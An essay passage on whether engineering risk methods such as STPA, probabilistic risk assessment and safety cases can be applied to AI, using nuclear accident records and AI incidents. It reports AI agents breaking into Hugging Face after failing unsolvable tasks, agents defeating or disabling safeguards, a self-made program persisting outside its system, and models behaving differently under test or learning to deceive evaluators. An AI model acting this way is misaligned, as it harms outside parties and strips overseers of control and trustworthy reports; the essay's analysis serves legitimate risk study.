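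Tests against expert judgement have been less encouraging. *The Competence Shadow* cites Qi and colleagues (2025), who tested whether four leading language models could carry out a HAZOP without human help. Only 19% to 37% of the resulting scenarios were valid. It also cites Charalampidou and colleagues (2024), who found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 suggested for an STPA.

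These figures measure how much of the AI's output was right, but not how many real hazards it missed. The missed hazards matter more here, because a reviewer can delete a bad scenario but can't see a missing one. The figures are also out of date, since the models of late 2026 are much better at long technical tasks. Those models would probably score higher, but somebody would have to repeat the tests to find out by how much.

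*The Competence Shadow* mainly argues that an engineer who starts from an AI's draft will search less widely for hazards. The draft influences which kinds of failure the engineer considers. The engineer spends most of the time checking what the draft contains, and may start to doubt a hazard that the AI left out. Managers who have seen the AI finish a draft in minutes may also shorten the schedule.

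The paper illustrates this with invented numbers. An engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards, and the AI finds 65%. After seeing the AI's draft, the engineer considers only 80% of the possible failures, spends 30% of the effort looking for new ones, keeps 70% of those that the AI didn't mention, and has 60% of the usual time:

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

The engineer is now only a tenth as good at finding hazards, so finds about 9% of those the AI missed. Together they find 68% of the hazards (65% plus 9% of the remaining 35%), which is less than the engineer would find alone. The result is much better if the engineer finishes a list first and then asks the AI to look for gaps. The second column applies the same formulas to a better AI.

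| Way of working | If the AI finds 65% | If the AI finds 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% | 85% |
| AI drafts, then engineer reviews | 68% | 91% |
| Engineer lists hazards, then AI looks for gaps | 90% | 92% |

*The Competence Shadow* says that the effect of an AI tool depends entirely on how people use it, "not how capable it is". Its formulas contradict this, because they show that reviewing a draft is better than working alone once the AI is good enough. The paper puts that break-even point at 74%, but its formula gives about 84%.

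None of the reductions comes from measurements of safety engineers. The paper's best experimental evidence is from a study of 758 consultants, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023). Still, asking engineers to write their own list first is a sensible precaution. It takes longer than reviewing a draft, but it gives better results in both columns of the table and doesn't require anyone to know how good the AI is.

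### Rules that don't need a complete list

Defenders of preventive rules reply that engineers can start from a dangerous state of the system and don't have to list everything that might cause it. At Fukushima, a suitable rule would have been that flooding must not disable all emergency power. It would have covered a tsunami, a storm surge or a burst pipe, without anyone having to predict which would occur or how high the water would rise. Engineers could have met it by putting some of the backup power equipment higher up or in watertight rooms.

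A similar rule might have helped at OpenAI. The test that led to the break-in had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the incident. An analyst could have asked what an agent does when it can't succeed, and required that it always have an acceptable way to give up. The analyst would not have needed to predict that the agents would end up at Hugging Face.

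Dangerous states are easier to list than their causes because there are far fewer of them, but somebody still has to think of them. One such state is agents with separate tasks starting to work together, which OpenAI was slow to recognise.

Generic barriers, such as the chemical plant's blast wall, don't need a complete list either, but they may depend on something that the accident has already destroyed. Fukushima's operators quickly prepared water lines to cool the reactors with low-pressure pumps, such as those on fire engines, which could have helped in almost any loss of cooling. But the pressure inside the reactors was too high for the pumps, and the operators could not release it in time. The flood had cut power to the valves, and nobody had provided a way to release the pressure after a complete loss of power.

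An engineer who installs a generic barrier therefore needs a good list of what the barrier depends on. That list is much shorter than a list of all possible accidents, and inspectors can check it by tracing pipes and cables.

These replies are a weaker defense of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). A watertight room can protect the generators from a flood that nobody imagined, but an analyst who hasn't thought of the flood can't include it in the estimate of total risk.

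### Checking old lists against later accidents

Companies could find out how often they fail to foresee hazards by comparing old hazard lists with what later went wrong. A company would give a dated list to an outside body before it started using a system. After each serious incident, independent scorers would check whether it was on the list.

| What the scorers find | What probably went wrong |
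|---|---|
| The hazard was on the list and had a rule | The rule was too weak, or people didn't follow it |
| The hazard was on the list but had no rule | People knew about it and didn't act |
| The hazard wasn't on the list | Nobody thought of it, or somebody dismissed it as not credible |

If most incidents fell into the first two rows, companies would gain more from stronger rules and from giving someone the authority to stop work than from longer lists. If most fell into the last row, companies would need better ways of finding hazards and more barriers that work whatever the cause.

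The scorers would have to agree in advance how specific an entry must be. Otherwise a company could write "the AI does something harmful" and claim to have predicted everything. Fukushima would be hard to score even with a careful rule, because tsunamis were on the list but a 15-metre one was not. The scorers should also include near misses, because a study of accidents alone would leave out the cases where a barrier worked.

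The biggest obstacle is secrecy. *The Competence Shadow* notes that companies usually keep incident databases private because they worry about liability and trade secrets. METR is trying to change this for AI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it has documented dozens of incidents in which agents misbehaved and wants AI companies to log them systematically and investigate the most serious, preferably with independent researchers. METR mainly wants to know why the agents misbehave, but investigators could also ask whether anyone at the company had written down the hazard beforehand and what happened to the warning.

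## Can the probabilities be trusted?

An analyst with a complete list of possible accidents would still have to estimate how likely each one is. Nuclear power is the best field for checking such estimates, because analysts have published them since the 1970s and several reactor cores have melted.

### The Lewis review

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated a reactor's chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 a year. Two years later the NRC asked seven specialists with widely differing views on nuclear safety to review it. Their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), found errors in both directions. The 1975 study dealt badly with common-cause failures and may have left out accidents, which would make its estimate too low. But it also gave operators no credit for improvising, as they had during a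 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, and borrowed pessimistic assumptions from regulators, which would make the estimate too high.

The reviewers couldn't tell which errors were larger. They were "certain" only that the study had understated its margin of error, and could not say by how much. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report television interview, the host asked Lewis whether the findings might be right but there was no way to measure whether they were. "That's exactly right," Lewis replied. The electricity industry was more confident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an industry reply, argues that the study's figures were probably too high and that, if they were too low, it was by a factor of less than four.

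Lewis and colleagues still wanted the NRC to use the method more. Where data were thin, they advised analysts to give upper and lower bounds, or just map how accidents unfold, and not to feel they had to put a number on everything. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than the operating record alone could prove.

### Counting melted cores

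Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight accidents with significant melting at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years, or one in about 1,900. The makers of three newer designs had claimed accident rates between one in 1.4 million and one in 10 million reactor-years. Even the highest of those rates would produce an average of only about 0.01 accidents in 15,247 reactor-years. Raju concluded that the claims were almost certainly wrong, even if safety had improved rapidly over time.

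However, none of the eight accidents happened at a reactor of a newer design. The accidents are strong evidence that reactors in general are not that safe, but weaker evidence about a design that removes the causes of those accidents.

The observed rate also depends on what counts as an accident. The NRC report *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) lists several published counts. The table combines some of them with Raju's.

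| Accidents included | Number | One accident in |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage at any reactor that ever supplied a grid, including early experimental ones | 11 | 1,300 reactor-years |
| Significant melting at commercial reactors | 8 | 1,900 reactor-years |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 2,500 reactor-years |
| Only accidents rated 5 or higher on the seven-level international scale, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 5,000 reactor-years |
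| American water-cooled reactors only | 1 | 3,840 reactor-years |

Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because three reactors melted, and all three contributed operating years to the total. That count is right for calculating how often cores melt, but one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence that the estimates are wrong.

Recent assessments of American plants give an average of about one accident in 20,000 reactor-years. The worldwide rate in Raju's two counts is eight to ten times as high. The American record is weaker evidence against these assessments. If the true rate were one in 20,000, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years would be about 17%, so Three Mile Island could have been bad luck. Siu and colleagues calculate that, allowing for chance, the American record is consistent with any rate between about one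 in 100,000 and one in 1,250.

Siu and colleagues object to worldwide counts because these treat all reactors as interchangeable and ignore the improvements that followed each accident. Even among American plants, the estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. The objection is fair, but every serious accident leads to changes, so the industry could always dismiss its record as describing reactors that no longer exist. Siu and colleagues accept that analysts should re-examine their methods when there is a large gap between the record and the estimates.

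The estimates are more reliable for individual parts than for whole accidents. NRC studies found that the failure rates in risk assessments generally matched the operating record for components such as pumps and valves. Agreement was also reasonable for four of five safety systems, with too little data to judge the fifth. The match for components is unsurprising because analysts take those failure rates from operating data. They have no comparable data on whole accidents, so they rely on a model of how the parts fail together. Siu and colleagues put the overall uncertainty at "orders of magnitude" and note that published ranges usually leave out uncertainty about the model itself.

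### When the reasoning may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such doubts matter most when an estimate is tiny. They were writing partly about fears that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. An expert who calculates the chance of a disaster gives the chance on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

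P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the figure in the expert's report. The second half of the formula adds the chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens. Suppose the report gives a figure of 1 in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

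The result is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the expert could not lower it much by calculating a smaller number.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Retractions undercount flawed papers, because editors retract only for serious flaws that somebody notices.

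If an estimated risk of 1 in a billion is flawed, the true risk is probably higher, because almost any other figure is higher. With an estimate of 50%, a flaw could equally mean that the true risk is lower.

The same formula applies to a reactor. Westinghouse estimated that its AP1000 design would suffer core damage about once in 2 million years. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the analysis is badly wrong, and in that case the reactor is no safer than the worldwide record of about one accident in 2,000 years, the combined estimate is about once in 180,000 years.

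The formula's weak point is that P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is usually a guess. If it were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the first example would be only 2 in a billion. The formula therefore can't replace the expert's estimate with a reliable one, but it does show that the expert needs a reason to think a mistake would be harmless.

A second, independent argument helps. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in a million. Analysts who use the same data or theory may make the same mistake, which would be another common-cause failure. The likelihood scale that Wisakanto and colleagues designed for AI includes bands below 1 in 10 million, which a single assessment of an opaque model could hardly ever justify using.

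### What AI risk models lack

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop of 22 experts, describes the difficulties of modeling AI risk. Murray and Wisakanto are co-authors, which means much of the criticism comes from people who build risk models.

The most obvious problem is the data. Benchmarks measure only capability. Incident records rarely show whether AI was involved, and sources disagree about the damage. AI's effect will also get harder to measure as more criminals use it, because there will be few attacks without AI to compare with.

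Most models also treat their inputs as independent. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

Suppose an attack has three steps, and an analyst doesn't know whether the attacker's AI is strong or weak. A strong AI succeeds at each step 80% of the time and a weak one 20%, and the two are equally likely. The average for each step is 50%, so an analyst who treats the steps as independent estimates the attack's chance of success as 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26%, so the analyst underestimates the risk by about half even though the average for each step is right.

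Analysts fill gaps in the data with *elicitation*, a structured way of getting probability estimates from experts. Few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons well enough to give useful answers. Skilled general forecasters might help, but nobody knows whether they can judge how much a particular AI ability would help with one step of a cyberattack. AI models can imitate experts cheaply, as they did in the cybercrime study, but then an AI is helping to judge the dangers of similar AI. An evaluator can't check the imitation just by comparing it with human answers, because groups of human experts also disagree with one another.

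The hardest problem is validating the models, because the AI catastrophes that analysts most want to predict haven't happened, and the models are meant to prevent them. Insurers, by contrast, can check a flood model against past floods. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as testing one component at a time or varying each input to see how much the result changes. These checks can expose a fragile model, but a model that passes them can still be wrong about the world.

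### How AI forecasters have done

Forecasts of AI progress offer some evidence about expert judgement, because people can now compare many of them with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own March 2025 article was also too cautious. Many people accused it of repeating company leaders' hype, but AI then advanced faster than its figures for the end of 2026 implied.

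Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. Cybench is also one of the two tests that Murray and colleagues used to estimate the effect of AI on cybercrime.

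These forecasts cover only what AI can do, which is one part of a risk estimate. In the earlier example of malicious software, the analyst gave a 50% chance that the model had the capability, a 4% chance of misuse and a 10% chance of severe harm, or 1 in 500 overall. If the first figure should have been 95%, the result would be about 1 in 260, which is in the same likelihood band. The other two figures could be wrong by a factor of ten, and the forecasting record has little evidence about them. A more capable model might also attract more criminals and help them succeed more often, in which case all three figures would be too low.

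Murray and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking experts what would happen if criminals had an AI that could do a certain task, so the experts don't have to predict when such an AI will exist. But a company that expects one in two years may get it in six months, before its safeguards are ready. Risk estimates that depend on a date therefore need a margin for faster progress.

Experts sometimes overestimate danger. Siu and colleagues note that early nuclear analysts relied on expert judgement to estimate how often accidents would begin, and later records showed that those estimates were too high.

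### What a rough number can still do

Supporters of probability estimates have several replies, one of which is to use probability bands, as Wisakanto and colleagues do. A band that covers a factor of ten can contain the error in the malicious software example, but not the much larger errors possible for rare disasters.

Companies can also choose experts who are *calibrated*, meaning that about 10% of the things they call 10% likely happen. They could test candidates on questions whose answers will be known within a few months. This would screen out overconfident people, but it can't show whether someone is good at judging a 1 in 10,000 chance, because that would take tens of thousands of such questions.

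Analysts can update an estimate as incidents occur. At the invented chemical plant, the engineers guessed that the AI would give a dangerous command once in ten years. A simple method counts that guess as ten years of experience with one dangerous command. If the AI then gives three dangerous commands in its first two years, the new estimate is (1 + 3) ÷ (10 + 2), or one every three years. More confident engineers might have counted their guess as 100 years of experience with ten dangerous commands. Their new estimate would be (10 + 3) ÷ (100 + 2), or about one every eight years, so a more confident guess takes longer to correct.

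Nuclear analysts routinely use methods like this to update component failure rates. Doing the same for AI is harder, because a new version of the software may behave so differently that experience with the old one no longer applies.

The strongest reply is that estimates can be badly wrong and still put hazards in the right order. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models might give different figures for the yearly damage even though the same safeguard reduces it most in both. The NRC reasons similarly when a nuclear plant's owner proposes a change. It looks at the difference between the estimated risks before and after the change, and Siu and colleagues explain that many errors affect both estimates in much the same way. At the chemical plant, removing the shared causes of failure would still be the best change even if dangerous commands were ten times as frequent as the engineers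 thought.

Ranking safety measures this way works only if the model has the right structure. The ranking may survive a wrong number, but omitting a connection, such as a shared cause, can reverse it. An analyst who left out shared causes would have calculated that a better temperature trip cut accidents tenfold and ranked it above halving the number of dangerous commands. With shared causes included, the better trip hardly reduces accidents and ranks below halving the commands.

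### Alternatives to a single probability

In *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment*, Aven and Zio (2010) criticise single probabilities because they hide how much evidence lies behind them. An analyst might give a probability of 0.7 after studying plenty of relevant data or almost none, and the number doesn't show which.

An analyst can instead give an interval, such as a chance of an accident between 0.1 and 0.4, without choosing a figure within that range. Treating every figure in the range as equally likely would add information that the analyst doesn't have.

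Aven and Zio discuss several ways of producing intervals:

- *Probability bound analysis* uses ordinary probabilities for well-understood inputs and plain ranges for the others. The analyst repeats the calculation at both ends of each range.
- *Possibility theory* lets an expert say that some values are more plausible than others without giving them probabilities. If a quantity must lie between 1 and 3 and is most likely to be 2, the analyst might conclude only that the chance of its being between 1.5 and 2.5 is at least 50%.
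- *Evidence theory* keeps support for a claim separate from support for its opposite. If a fault detector that is 90% reliable indicates that a pump has failed, an engineer can assign 0.9 to "failed" and nothing to "working". The remaining 0.1 stays unassigned, because an unreliable signal isn't evidence that the pump works.

Analysts studying a backup system for shutting down a nuclear reactor had good information about how often some of its parts failed but only rough ranges for others. After combining ordinary probabilities with possibility theory, they could say only that there was a 21% to 61% chance that the system's failure probability was 1% or less. A conventional analysis would have given a single figure for that chance, without showing this uncertainty.

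The statistician Dennis Lindley objected that intervals complicate matters unnecessarily. People measure length imperfectly too, but they report their best reading instead of inventing a new theory of length. Managers also consult experts partly to hear their best judgement, which a very wide interval doesn't provide. Aven and Zio admit that nobody has yet turned the alternatives into a convincing method for everyday use, and that most attempts are extremely hard to understand. They recommend that analysts keep giving their own probabilities, and add intervals, tests of the main assumptions and a description in words of what the numbers leave out.

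Whether an interval is useful depends on the decision. The €10 million barrier in the earlier example lowered the expected loss if the chance of an accident was above 1%, so an interval from 0.1% to 10% was not enough to decide whether to build it. An interval from 2% to 20% is also wide, but it would be enough because all of it is above 1%.

### Scoring forecasts of AI incidents

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that an international standard on risk assessment already calls for comparing predictions with outcomes. For AI, risk modellers could publish yearly forecasts of incidents that they define in advance, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems and that company disclosing it. Independent scorers would check the results.

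A common score for a forecast is the squared difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave an 80% chance to an event that happened would score (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. Someone who gave it 30% would score 0.49. Lower scores are better, and the average over many events shows who forecasts well.

The comparison should include a simple baseline, such as assuming that next year will have as many incidents as this year. If detailed risk models didn't beat that baseline over several years, companies would have little reason to pay for them. If they did, regulators could rely on them more for common kinds of harm.

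Such a contest couldn't directly test an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for a catastrophe, since even more than 15,000 reactor-years have not settled the argument about nuclear power. But scorers could test estimates of the steps that lead to a catastrophe, such as how often agents get past their isolation and how often a monitor stops them in time. The NRC does something similar when it estimates how close reactor incidents came to damaging the core.

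The test would need much better records. Ziosi and colleagues report that the main databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and don't share a format, so a fall in incidents might mean only that fewer people reported them. If an outside body kept companies' dated hazard lists, as proposed earlier, it could also keep their forecasts and require the companies to report every incident those forecasts covered.

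## Do methods built for machines work for AI that acts on its own?

Past incidents are a good guide only if the next system behaves much like the last one. This is roughly true of coolant pumps, which wear out at a fairly steady rate and work the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. An *AI agent*, an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, is less predictable. It may pursue the goal in a way nobody considered, learn from the results, and behave differently when there are signs of a test. Engineers developed worst-case analysis and PRA for equipment that doesn't do these things.

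### The case for borrowing from engineers

Joshua Achiam, who has served as OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued on Twitter in 2021 that people worried about AI catastrophe were making a very foolish mistake by rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields. In 2022 Achiam complained that hardly anybody in AI alignment wanted to "sit down and actually write a damn specification". Such a specification would run to hundreds of pages and set out how an AI should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable.

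David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, made a similar case in The Atlantic in autumn 2026. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he wants the industry to copy the layered safeguards of aviation and nuclear power. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes his call for "careful, time-consuming planning" before each release.

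Supporters of Leveson's methods can make the argument without asking for such a long document. A designer using STPA has to specify only the outcomes to avoid and the states in which they become possible, not everything the system does. If lightning must not strike a piece of equipment, the designer can make sure the equipment is never outdoors in a thunderstorm, without having to predict the lightning.

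Leveson's methods also cover the people around the machine. An analyst can treat the company supervising an agent as a controller and ask whether it gets accurate feedback, understands it, makes sensible decisions, and can still influence the agent. The same questions apply to the company's regulator, which may have too few staff to understand the reports it receives.

This way of thinking changes who gets blamed for an accident. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to describing the Hugging Face break-in as agents "going rogue" because that treats the agents' autonomy as the cause and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions, which included giving each agent considerable freedom to choose how to do its task. Leveson similarly traces human operators' errors to their surroundings.

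### A specification nobody can write

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies to Achiam in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes used to be a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. The instrument worked at the first attempt, although nobody could test it there beforehand. Engineers on such projects know exactly what the device must do and in what conditions, and they have a detailed model of how it works. When they test the device, they compare the measurements with the model's predictions. Even if the device passes, they can tell from an unexpected reading that the model is missing something.

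Byrnes then imagines an AI with the abilities of Jeff Bezos, told to found and run a company. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written a specification for its cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist yet. The AI would think of things its owners hadn't, which would make it both valuable and impossible to specify.

Byrnes thinks that specifying only what the AI must not do, as an STPA analyst would, also fails. An AI that follows the letter of the prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If an AI reliably followed their spirit, the single item "Don't do bad things" would be enough, but nobody knows how to build such an AI.

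Byrnes dismisses lists too quickly, because they are also useful to people who build barriers around an AI. In the earlier example, a bank can reject every unsigned transfer above €10,000 whether or not the AI follows the rule. The objection is stronger for harms that such barriers can't block, such as dangerous advice.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests a more modest aim, which is to make AI extremely reliable at narrow tasks. Byrnes compares this to designing a car for a warm, dry indoor track. The car may work 99.99% of the time there and still fail at high speed in cold rain. Engineers could predict its behaviour in the rain if they understood how its tyres grip, but developers have no comparable understanding of their models. Narrow reliability may be enough for the chemical plant's controller, which does the same job every day, but not for an agent that its owners send into situations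 they couldn't test.

Byrnes still thinks engineers' practices are the "bare minimum" for powerful AI, which would also have to work the first time in conditions nobody could rehearse. The specification would probably have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions, and Byrnes admits having no idea how to write or test one. Byrnes and Achiam therefore agree on much of the standard but disagree about whether anyone knows how to meet it.

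### Where the system ends

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student among the safety researchers at the University of York, finds difficulties at an even earlier step, when analysts define the system and its operating conditions. Analysts who draw the system boundary too small miss risks, and those who draw it too large become responsible for risks they can't control. When they set the operating conditions, they usually consider intended use and leave out deliberate attacks. Long argues that applying these steps to advanced AI raises the same unsolved scientific problems studied in "agent foundations", a field that tries to work out what agents and goals fundamentally are.

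The system boundary is easy to draw when the chemical plant's AI only sets a water valve. Suppose the company also lets the AI order parts and write software, and it writes a program that keeps running on a supplier's computer. The company didn't design the program and may not know about it. If the analysts leave the program outside the boundary, nobody assesses it, but if they include it, the system can grow without anyone's approval.

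Operating conditions are just as hard to fix in advance. An agent can change its surroundings and so reach conditions that its designers excluded, whereas a self-driving car doesn't create fog. Agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, even though, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target the company. Intended use is also harder to distinguish from attack, because an agent can work against its safeguards while doing a legitimate task for a legitimate user.

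### Which method suffers more

An agent can undermine both probabilistic and worst-case analysis without any harmful aim. Suppose the chemical plant's temperature trip is offline for testing one hour a year, and the tank that catches vapour from the relief valve is offline for emptying nine hours a year. If the timing of the two jobs is unrelated, they will overlap for an average of about four seconds a year. A probabilistic analyst will find that the overlap adds almost nothing to the risk, and a worst-case analyst may exclude it as not credible.

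The company then asks an AI agent to schedule maintenance so that the plant loses as little production as possible. One crew visit is cheaper than two, and working during a batch avoids a shutdown, so the agent books both jobs for the same hour, with the feed open. It does this without breaking the rule against changing the trip's settings. The reactor runs without either safeguard for an hour a year, about 1,000 times as long as the analysts expected. A human scheduler could make the same mistake, but an agent that compares thousands of schedules is more likely to find a combination that the analysts left out.

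The problem is worse if the agent is working against its safeguards, especially for PRA, which assumes that improving one safeguard doesn't change the failure rates of the others. That holds for machines, since a better thermometer doesn't make a valve jam more often. But an agent that can't get past one safeguard may turn to another, so the second safeguard's past record no longer predicts how often it will fail. If the agent can disable several safeguards together, multiplying their separate failure rates gives much too low a probability that they all fail, as it did when the plant's AI could switch off the trip.

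The analyst could instead ask how likely the safeguards are to hold if the agent tries to defeat them. But against a very capable agent, that depends mainly on whether there is a weakness to find, which is a question for worst-case analysis. The analyst would also have to estimate how likely the agent is to try, and there are few records to base that estimate on.

Worst-case analysis is also weaker against a capable agent. Engineers keep the analysis manageable by leaving out accidents that would require an extremely unlikely coincidence, but a capable agent can bring such coincidences about. Engineers can repair the method by ignoring likelihood for anything the agent can influence and assuming that every safeguard within its reach fails at the worst moment. At the plant, the new rule would require the feed valve to stay shut whenever the trip or the vapour tank is out of service, and an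 interlock that the agent can't change would enforce it. The rule works whether an efficient schedule, a careless manager or a hostile agent caused the outage.

This repair can make an agent less useful. An agent with internet access and permission to write software can influence so much that engineers may have few safeguards left to rely on. They then have to restrict what it can reach. PRA still works for the pumps and valves, and for ordinary mistakes that an agent makes often enough for engineers to count.

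Both methods also depend on tests. An AI that behaves differently when it detects signs of a test may pass in harsh conditions and still fail in milder ones, because a staged emergency may be easier to recognise than ordinary work. The same problem affects statistical estimates. After 10,000 random trials with no failures, an analyst can normally be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but only if the AI behaves the same way in use as in the trials.

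*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, explains how training can make an AI's failures harder to detect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it in a series whose authors speak for themselves, not for the institute as a whole. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. When a test catches an AI deceiving its developers, the failure is evident, and they can investigate. If they then train the AI to pass that test, it may become more honest or better at deceiving them. The test can no longer show which, so the failure may now be hidden.

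### The argument over safety cases

Safety cases have influenced AI policy more than any other engineering method. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers use them too, to inform their own decisions and to satisfy regulators.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at York, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Most AI safety cases are arguments that a model can be released because testers looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find enough to worry about. In aerospace, a system is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want an AI safety case to start before training, with decisions such as what to leave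 out of the training data, and to continue until the developer retires the model. Otherwise it may become "paper safety", a document that only confirms what the company had already decided.

They also point out that people justify safety cases for AI by the record of safety cases in other industries. That record is weak support if developers leave out the practices that produced it. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 address part of this criticism because they apply while a model is still in training.

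Feakins and colleagues expect some practices to transfer well, such as keeping a log of hazards and naming a person who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. They are less hopeful about many quantitative methods and about mathematical proofs for large models. Their treatment of extinction is less convincing. They note that even a negligible chance of extinction seems to make the risk infinite, and they suggest the ALARP principle as a remedy. But no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss, so under ALARP the developer could never stop adding safeguards. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), a broader framework from assurance researchers, also covers frontier models and considers social as well as technical causes of harm.

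The researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries instead that safety cases are bad for developers' judgement, and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of doing that. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* gives both sides some support, since writing a case makes researchers state their assumptions but also encourages them to look for reasons to call the model safe. It quotes Joshua Clymer, co-author of an early framework for AI safety cases, who says that thinking about them drew attention to faults too rare to appear in tests but common enough to matter in use. For example, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests, but will occur about ten times a day if customers give the model a million tasks a day.

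In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a research group, Westover (2026) argues more basically that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Starting the safety case earlier doesn't solve this. Records of design decisions are good evidence about an aircraft because engineers know what a thicker wing spar does, but a developer can record every change to the training data and still not know how the model will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

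### When nobody can make the case

One reply is that the safety case has done its job if no convincing argument can be made, because no dangerous model should then get through. The engineer writing for MIRI says that mature industries don't begin operations whose safety they can't guarantee at the required level of confidence. Westover's definition of the scheme is similar. If outside auditors find a company's argument unconvincing, the company has to halt development until it deals with their concerns.

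Westover doubts that auditors would be so strict. The arguments will be complicated, there is no agreed standard for judging them, and companies will be under great pressure to continue. Auditors may therefore approve weak cases, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' endorsement. This is a prediction about how people will behave, so the reply holds only if the auditors are independent and the company has to stop when the evidence is inconclusive.

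Westover also thinks that waiting for a safety case to fail could mean stopping too late. For example, thieves could steal a company's methods before it has released or even built a dangerous model. Westover would rather have simple limits now, such as a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, while researchers develop a better science of risk assessment. Such a cap would be a preventive rule that needs no probability estimate. Westover acknowledges that a pause could also last too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first.

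Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagrees that developers should stop. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk isn't fixed, because it depends on how carefully people build and govern AI. He wants slower development and legal requirements for risk assessment, but believes that AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But he complains that Amodei gives no argument for the claim that careful work can make the risks of AI acceptable.

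Amodei's promise also leaves the burden of proof with people who think AI is unsafe, whereas a strict safety case would put it on the developer.

The engineer writing for MIRI argues that even a rough estimate is enough to decide. In a 2023 survey, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave the Manhattan Project if the chance that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. The lower survey figure is about 17,000 times Compton's limit. If the experts had overestimated the risk a thousandfold, it would still be about 17 times his limit.

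The engineer concedes that the comparison is crude, because it leaves out the benefits of AI and the survey figure covers a whole field instead of one project. The survey also measured opinions about something that has never happened. Compton's colleagues could use physical laws to calculate the risk before they tested the bomb, but AI developers have no equivalent laws.
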